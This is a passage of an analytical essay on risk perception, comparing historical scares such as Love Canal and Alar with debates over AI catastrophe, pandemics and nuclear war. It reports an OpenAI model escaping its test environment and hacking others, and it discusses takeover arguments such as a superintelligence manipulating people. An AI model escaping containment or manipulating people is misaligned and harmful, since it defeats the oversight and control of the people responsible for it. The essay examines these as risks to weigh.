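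In May 1980 the *New York Times* put on its front page a study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Reviewers later rejected the study as unsound. Residents also held two EPA officials hostage that May, and the next day Carter ordered 700 more families relocated. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

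Kuran and Sunstein find both parts of a cascade in this history. Residents received test results as bare numbers they couldn't interpret, so they relied on one another. People who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of helping a cover-up. But the law also had origins other than the publicity. The EPA was drafting a bill before the 1978 headlines, and Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, writes that contamination in other communities also led to the hearings behind the law.

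Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the Love Canal waste ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Later research on deaths supports them. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people, 725 of whom died between 1979 and 1996. Their overall death rate was 4 per cent above that of New York State outside New York City, a difference that could easily be chance, and deaths from cancer were no higher than expected. Fatal heart attacks were 39 per cent more common than in the state but no more common than in the surrounding county. Deaths from injuries, including accidents and suicides, were 41 per cent above the state rate, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The researchers had no data on anyone who died before 1978.

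The evidence on births is less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) reports that babies born there before the relocation were more likely to be premature than babies in the state as a whole. It also cites an earlier analysis of stored blood, which found higher levels of two chemicals in people who had lived closest to the canal than in people who had lived farther away. The chemicals probably reached residents' bodies, then, and may have harmed some pregnancies. The danger was real but smaller than the headlines suggested. Congress could still have saved more lives by spending the money on reducing smoking, which was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

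### Alar

Growers sprayed the chemical Alar on apples to control the fruit's growth and colour. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* told about 40 million viewers that Alar could cause cancer, showing a skull and crossbones over a red apple. The programme's estimates came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and implied that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Schools stopped serving apples, and Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

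Kuran and Sunstein treat the Alar scare as a panic over a dubious or minor hazard. But the journalist Negin reports in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996) that the EPA decided to ban Alar in late 1989 because long-term exposure posed "unacceptable risks to public health". The courts also dismissed the apple growers' lawsuit against the programme because the growers could not show the broadcast was false, though the courts did not find that it was true. NRDC's *All About Alar* adds that the baby food company Gerber had stopped accepting apples treated with Alar by 1986, so some buyers had acted on the evidence before any television audience panicked.

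Negin accepts that viewers overreacted by mistaking a danger that builds up over years of exposure for an immediate one. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported criticism that few news stories had compared Alar with other risks or explained why the estimates differed so much.

The alarm may have led to a second cascade in the opposite direction. Negin found about eighty articles from 1995 and 1996 that said whether Alar had been dangerous, and nearly all treated the affair as a false alarm. One repeated the industry's claim, which the EPA called nonsense, that a child would have to eat as many as 800 apples a day for several years to be harmed. By then at least twelve states had passed laws against disparaging farm products. Memorable stories of foolish panics can also distort policy by making officials too slow to believe the next warning.

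### What the EPA's experts would have put first

In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, which compared 31 environmental problems. A task force of about 75 EPA managers and specialists spent nine months ranking them on four kinds of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damage to buildings. In *EPA Journal* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the rankings with Roper Organization polls on 15 environmental issues. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, compared the rankings with the agency's own efforts. The table combines both comparisons for some of the largest mismatches.

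| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | Public concern, out of 15 | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1st | High |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
| Pesticides on food | High | 7th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and property | 15th | Low |

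Morgenstern, who ran the EPA's policy analysis office, concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its experts' estimates. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, later reported that federal spending followed the same pattern, with far more going to waste sites than to indoor air pollution or pesticides. It blamed the laws as well as public attention, because the EPA worked under about a dozen separate statutes that left it little freedom to move resources. One of them was Superfund, which Congress had passed after Love Canal.

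Most people who were concerned about chemical waste must have learned about the danger from other people or the news rather than from personal experience. In the polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 per cent thought there was toxic waste near enough to threaten their own health.

The mismatch doesn't prove the agency was wasting money. The experts judged the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already spending heavily on it. Morgenstern thought this was true of some water pollution but not of waste sites, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of spending. The experts also used their judgment to fill large gaps in the data. They didn't consider how much each risk would cost to reduce, or fairness and consent, which the public may reasonably care about.

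Global warming is the closest of these cases to AI catastrophe. Allen thought people ranked it last because its effects were far in the future and hard to imagine, it had many causes with no obvious culprit, and few people had heard of it. He expected concern to rise as people learned more.

### Terrorism, climate change and Iraq

Twenty years later, Americans knew much more about climate change, but their government was still doing little about it. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, pointed out that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it was expected to spend under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. He argued that Americans were weighing costs and benefits intuitively, expecting action against terrorism to protect them soon, but climate policy to cost them money now and bring benefits later,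 mostly to other people.

Sunstein thought several biases had influenced that judgment. Everyone could recall the attacks of 11 September, and people tend to neglect probability when an outcome is terrible. They were also outraged at the attackers, whereas nobody sets out to change the climate. But bias doesn't explain all of the difference, because other countries would have shared the benefits of American emission cuts. He predicted that Americans would support strong climate policy only if it seemed cheap or if a salient incident convinced them they would soon gain much from it. The large climate law of 2022 fits the first condition, since it relied mostly on subsidies.

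In arguing for the Iraq war, the Bush administration used an image in place of evidence. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons programmes, a "smoking gun" that might come as a mushroom cloud. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had used the same image a month earlier. Listeners could easily picture a nuclear explosion, but that was not evidence that Iraq was close to having a bomb. The image also made a lack of proof sound like a reason to hurry. Congress authorised the war within days. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

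The phrase was only one influence on that vote. Most US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed, and the previous year's attacks had made many politicians unwilling to take chances. Price's rule that people can safely ignore a disaster only if it is extremely improbable would have justified investigating Iraq carefully, but justifying an invasion would also have required counting the people it would kill.

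### Pandemic money before and after COVID-19

After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave states and cities more than $900 million a year through the main federal grant for public health emergencies. By 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, the grant had fallen to about $675 million, even before allowing for inflation.

The US government spent heavily on the COVID-19 emergency, but preparing for the next pandemic soon became a lower priority. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan for future pandemics, which Congress never funded in full. In March 2022, with American deaths approaching a million, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 money from a spending bill so that it could pass. In August 2025 the government cancelled nearly $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, which had been among the first vaccines available against COVID-19.

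The pandemic was still going on in March 2022, so Congress can't have forgotten it. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since a country that has bought equipment doesn't need to buy it again every year. But COVID-19 had also left people with bitter memories of closed schools and arguments over vaccines, and many wanted to hear no more about it. Remembering a disaster can therefore also turn voters against precautions.

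### Two AI laws in California

In autumn 2025 California passed one AI law after publicised deaths and another about disasters that had not happened. The first, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Parents had sued chatbot companies after the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

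The second law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

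SB 53 shows that governments sometimes act on dangers without known victims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks before the chatbot law, but it had taken longer to pass and demanded less than its supporters first wanted. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice, which helped shape SB 53. The law mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, and only the state's attorney general can sue them over violations.

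The deaths did not guarantee a strict law either. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. The two laws also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including which companies they affect and how hard those companies lobbied. Still, the two cases suggest that known victims make it easier to pass a law, and that lawmakers will sometimes accept expert argument instead, at least when complying costs companies little.

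### Federal commitments in 2026

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

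The accord followed a summer in which an OpenAI model reportedly escaped from its test environment and hacked others, the incident that horrified people in Engagious's focus groups. This sequence fits the usual route from a focusing event to political action. However, public concern about AI had been growing for years, congressional elections were five weeks away, and companies may have hoped that voluntary promises would spare them binding laws. The timing alone doesn't establish which of these mattered most. The incident killed nobody, so if it did prompt the accord, governments can respond to a visible warning before anyone dies.

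### AI in official lists of risks

The World Economic Forum asks about 1,300 experts and leaders each year how severe global risks are. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Neither infectious diseases nor nuclear, biological and chemical hazards made the top ten over either period. This is the reverse of the public's ranking of threats to humanity. But the AI category covers harm of any size, and respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs rather than extinction.

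The British government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes a reasonable worst case for each danger, then scores its likelihood and impact. It gives a pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years and its highest impact rating, catastrophic. It also scores nuclear hazards, such as an accident at a civil nuclear site. The government discusses AI mainly in a separate analysis of chronic risks (long-term problems that develop gradually). It does not score a loss of control over AI in the same way.

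Officials may plan less for a danger that lacks concrete detail, such as an AI catastrophe, even when they take it seriously. They can plan hospital beds for a pandemic because past pandemics show roughly how many people might fall ill. Without a similar case for AI, they would struggle to write a scenario specific enough for a hospital or power company to know what to prepare for.

### Does talk of catastrophe lock in policy?

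Some critics think the idea of AI catastrophe already influences governments too much. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers, argues that the catastrophic narrative is "creating political lock-in effects" and drawing attention away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. The next year the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often given such warnings, to help lead work on its code of practice for AI. The review also cites SB 1047 and the political connections of Elon Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

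These examples show that the idea has reached powerful people, but not that it has locked in any policy. A policy is locked in when it persists because it has become hard to reverse, even if the reasons for it have weakened. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster, so his influence hardly suggests that fear of catastrophe controls policy. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems as part of the same narrative, but the letter did not produce a pause.

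Concern about catastrophe has not clearly reduced action on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make the public care less about present harms, and California passed its chatbot law within weeks of SB 53. But legislators have limited time, so the two concerns could still compete for attention elsewhere.

Superfund is an example of lock-in. The programme had its own staff, legal duties and budget, and Congress kept adding money after the EPA's experts had ranked waste sites below many other problems. The AI measures of 2025 and 2026 have created much less that would be hard to undo. That could change if an AI disaster led Congress to set up a large agency in a hurry, with duties designed around that disaster.

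## When is concreteness evidence about a risk, and when is it a bias?

Nuclear weapons and germs have killed enormous numbers of people, and AI has not. That is a good reason to be more confident that a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill millions than that AI could. It is a much weaker reason to think either is more likely than AI to end humanity, because none of the three has ever done so.

### The objection and the reply

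In 2023 a group of AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disagreed in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They accept that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, could conceivably wipe out humanity. But they argue that governments should spend their limited money and attention on problems such as surveillance and biased decisions, which they call "existing risks, not hypothetical ones".

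Defenders of the warning can reply that this preference is just the availability heuristic. Peter Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, describes people who hear of a catastrophe bigger than any they know of, conclude that it must be extremely unlikely, and stop worrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. People in 1700 could not have pictured a virus made in a laboratory, but their inability to picture one was not evidence that it would never be made.

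The reply doesn't settle the matter, because people who judge by past cases are often right, as when insurers set car premiums. It also doesn't address the critics' main argument. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive. They add that it could manage without us only if mining, shipping and power generation were all automated, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get around such obstacles by making money on financial markets or manipulating people. Calling either side biased doesn't show which is right.

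The objection doesn't settle the matter either. Richards and colleagues mention that large asteroids have hit the Earth before, but they think it is sensible for governments to spend little on preventing another strike, because one is improbable. By their own reasoning, a past case is not enough to make a danger a priority. Its priority depends on how probable it is, and a lack of past cases is only one clue to that.

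### A test for evidence

A cue should raise someone's estimate of a risk only if the cue is more likely to be present when the risk is high than when it is low. The smell of smoke should therefore raise someone's estimate that their house is on fire, but a framed photograph of a burning house should not, because it would be on the wall either way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the size of the change:

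new odds that the risk is high = old odds × (chance of the cue if the risk is high ÷ chance of the cue if it is low)

Suppose a danger is either serious, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, or slight, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Someone with no other information starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Cue | Chance of the cue if the danger is serious | Chance if it is slight | Ratio | New belief that the danger is serious |
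|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic has killed millions in the past 80 years | 80% | 8% | 10 | 91% |
| A popular film shows machines taking over | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| No AI catastrophe has happened in five years of capable AI | 90% | 99.5% | 0.91 | 48% |

The first row uses the chance of at least one disaster in 80 years, which is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ (about 0.80) for the serious danger and 1 − 0.999⁸⁰ (about 0.08) for the slight one. A past pandemic is therefore strong evidence that pandemics are a serious danger. Likewise, a past bombing is evidence because it shows that the weapon works and that a government was willing to use it.

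A film about hostile machines is not itself evidence of the risk, because studios make such films when audiences enjoy them, whether or not the machines are possible. The director might have consulted worried experts, whose reasons would be evidence, but a viewer who already knew those reasons would learn nothing more about the risk from the film.

Two of the three parts of concreteness, past cases and a known way of doing harm, can be evidence about a risk. The third, a clear image, can't be evidence on its own. The destruction of Hiroshima is evidence about nuclear weapons, but someone who already knows what happened there gets no further evidence from another photograph of the ruins, even if it frightens them more.

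### How much does "it has never happened" count for?

The absence of past cases is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how long the danger has had a chance to appear. In the table, five years without a case lower the probability that AI is a serious danger only from 50 to 48 per cent, while eighty years would lower it to 18 per cent. If the danger can come only from systems more capable than any yet built, there would be no past cases whether or not AI is dangerous, so the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

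El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the strongest claim for this kind of evidence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. El Louadi argues that sixty years without this runaway process, or the other developments that lead to disaster in such theories, require "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". The update should be in that direction, but most of those sixty years shouldn't count as evidence, because computers were too limited to start such a process even if Good was correct.

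Under the same rule, sceptics must also count developments that are more likely if Good was right. El Louadi stressed that human researchers had made every major advance in AI design. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. This is one step that a runaway process would need, though it is not itself such a process.

A past without catastrophe is much better evidence about natural dangers than about new technologies. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports an estimate that the chance of a natural event wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived. A critic cited in the review objects that modern civilisation may be more fragile than earlier societies were. In any case, our ancestors never lived alongside advanced AI, so their survival is no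 evidence that it is safe.

### What have past disasters demonstrated?

COVID-19 is strong evidence about pandemics that kill millions but weak evidence about extinction, since a virus like it could easily have appeared whether or not some other germ could kill everyone. Suppose the chance of such a pandemic was 80 per cent if the risk of extinction from germs is high and 70 per cent if it is low. Someone who thought high and low risk equally likely should then raise their probability that the risk is high only from 50 to 53 per cent.

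The worst disasters in history also fell well short of extinction. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and epidemics that followed European colonists killed an estimated 90 per cent of the Indigenous people of the Americas. Yet he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself. Engineered germs are more worrying, but assessments of their chance of causing extinction over the coming century range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30.

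By one estimate, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Another research team expects less smoke and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to cope with other threats.

Every possible cause of human extinction is partly hypothetical, but AI is more hypothetical than nuclear war or an epidemic, because scientists know far more about how those would begin than about how people might lose control of AI. Still, someone who rejects AI as a cause of extinction only because it has no precedent would have to reject every other cause too.

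In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, applies different standards of evidence to nuclear weapons and AI. He calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so Lewis must be relying on an argument about what thousands of warheads would do. That argument rests on much better-known physics than any argument about AI, which is a fair reason to trust it more, but not a reason to call the argument about AI "nonsense with no basis in fact", as Lewis does.

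*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the immediate severity of a catastrophe from its effect on humanity's future. In a simple form, the chance that a catastrophe will happen and lead to extinction is:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × chance of extinction if it happens

Suppose a nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity if it does, while an AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity if it does. With these invented figures, nuclear war would be ten times as likely to happen but half as likely to cause extinction (0.1 per cent against 0.2). Past cases mainly help us estimate how likely each event is to happen.

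*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could permanently lose meaningful control through gradual changes in institutions. Such a loss might never look like a catastrophe, so anyone waiting for a sudden disaster as proof of the danger could miss it.

### Does a biased cause make a belief false?

Lewis also offers a psychological explanation for the fear of AI, arguing that films made after 1945, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, taught audiences that out-of-control science threatens humanity, and that people have since lost faith that democracies can manage change. Lewis introduces this explanation with the sentence "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not".

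C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for this way of arguing. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), he complains of people who assume that an opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly, when they must first show that he is wrong. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *The Archimedean Urge*, notes that every belief depends on accidents such as where we were born and how we were educated. If such a cause were enough to make a belief false, every belief would be false.

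Learning where a belief came from can still be a good reason to give it up. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke (2021) imagine that Nysha reads in a book that monarch butterflies live in Namibia, then learns that the author knew nothing about Namibia and made everything up. Nysha should stop relying on the book for this belief. But she has not learned that Namibia has no monarchs, and she may have other good reasons to think it does.

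Someone who fears AI only because of *Terminator* is in Nysha's position. They should stop believing that AI is dangerous, but they have not learned that it is safe. Suppose an engineer enjoyed the same film as a child and later studied how AI systems behave in tests. The engineer has other reasons for concern, and a critic would have to answer those.

The same argument applies to people who dismiss the risk from AI because they can't picture a disaster. Their difficulty in imagining one is no evidence of safety, so it shouldn't make them more confident. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, so people who rely on it can keep a little of their confidence. But both groups need a further argument to call the risk negligible.

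Anyone who blames a ranking on bias also has to show that the bias affected it. In experiments, films had little effect on most people's views of killer robots, and Pachur's 2024 reanalysis found little sign that estimates of common causes of death follow the news. A person may also rank nuclear war first because of concerns about fairness or consent, which Slovic defended as reasonable grounds for dread.

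Lewis's better argument is a list of past alarms that proved false, including predictions in the 1960s of mass famine. If people predict disaster whether or not one is coming, their warnings carry little information. But by the test above, an uninformative warning should leave an estimate unchanged, not lower it. One of Lewis's examples was also only partly a false alarm. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. The predicted toll was too high, but a pandemic arrived within a year.

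### What do the two sides disagree about?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that optimists and pessimists about AI argue more about what will happen and why than about what has already happened. This suggests that the lack of past cases may not be the main source of their disagreement. The researchers used language models to pick out the reasons that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views on AI, in episodes from 2018 to 2026. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning first diverged.

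Claims about facts and claims about causes and forecasts each made up about 39 per cent of the speakers' premises. But claims about causes and forecasts accounted for 66 per cent of these basic disagreements, compared with 19 per cent for facts and 11 per cent for values.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both appeal to the past. LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy argues that safe superintelligence would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has ever achieved. They disagree about which part of history is the better guide and about whether people would get a second chance after a failure. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't answer either question.

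The study is a limited guide to public opinion because podcast guests are unusually practised at giving reasons, and the researchers studied what the guests said rather than what had caused their beliefs. Someone who dismisses an AI catastrophe because they can't picture one might still give a technical argument.

### Do experts escape the bias?

Experts know more arguments than the public does, but they have no more AI catastrophes to learn from. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible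 to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

The ranking by concern differed from the ranking by severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks had the same average severity (3.49 out of 5) as competition between developers, which could lead them to release unsafe systems. But weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, and competition was not in the top five.

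A cyberattack is easier to picture than a race between companies, so experts may partly be judging by what comes to mind. Saeri and colleagues suggest salience as one explanation for why overreliance ranks differently on severity and concern. But the experts also gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 17 per cent for competition, which could justify greater concern. The two rankings also came from different groups, because experts rated severity only in areas they knew, while everyone could choose any risk as a concern.

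Imagery may have influenced the severity ratings too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably picture the severity levels more easily for security threats than for gradual social change. Asking about severity instead of concern therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer.

The experts' probabilities are also hard to take literally. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Their definition of catastrophic harm also includes losses of more than $100 billion, so it covers events far smaller than an AI catastrophe.

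Saeri and colleagues list other reasons for caution. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes, especially for dangers that, unlike cybercrime, have no past cases to base an estimate on, such as AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend.

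### Neglected or overrated compared with what?

To say whether the public underrates or overrates AI risk, a researcher needs a figure to compare the public's answers with. The table shows how the assessment of an 8 per cent answer changes across five published figures for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster caused by AI.

| Source of the figure | Estimate | An answer of 8 per cent would look |
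|---|---|---|
| Participants in a forecasting tournament, for this century | About 3% | Too high |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | Too high |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher, for the coming century | 10% | Too low |
| 241 language models in 2026 | 10% | Too low |
| AI researchers in 2023, average | 16.2% | Too low |

Saeri and colleagues cite the first figure, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the third. Both figures for AI researchers come from the same 1,321 people, whose answers Kestin and Soares compared with those of their Harvard audience. The average is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A critic could therefore use the same survey to accuse the public of either mistake.

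The figures also cover different periods and outcomes. Two of them cover about a century, while the question put to AI researchers had no time limit. Some concern extinction alone, and others include permanent loss of power. Even if everyone had answered the same question, an average would not show who was right. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

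AI models can't supply a neutral answer either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers, but a model's answers depend on how its developer trained it. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

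When people want a figure badly enough, they may mistake an assumption for an estimate. Sandman describes how a British review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction for a model. A 2016 report on global catastrophic risks treated this as an estimate, and The Atlantic reported that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. The report's publishers later admitted the mistake, and The Atlantic corrected its article.

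Some rankings are more reasonable than others, even without an agreed figure. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Astronomers are fairly confident of this because they have tracked 95 per cent of such asteroids. All five estimates for AI are thousands of times higher. Anyone who finds even the lowest of them roughly plausible should therefore rank AI well above asteroids, even though only asteroids have a precedent. Comparing AI with nuclear war or engineered pandemics is much harder because experts' estimates of those dangers are uncertain too.
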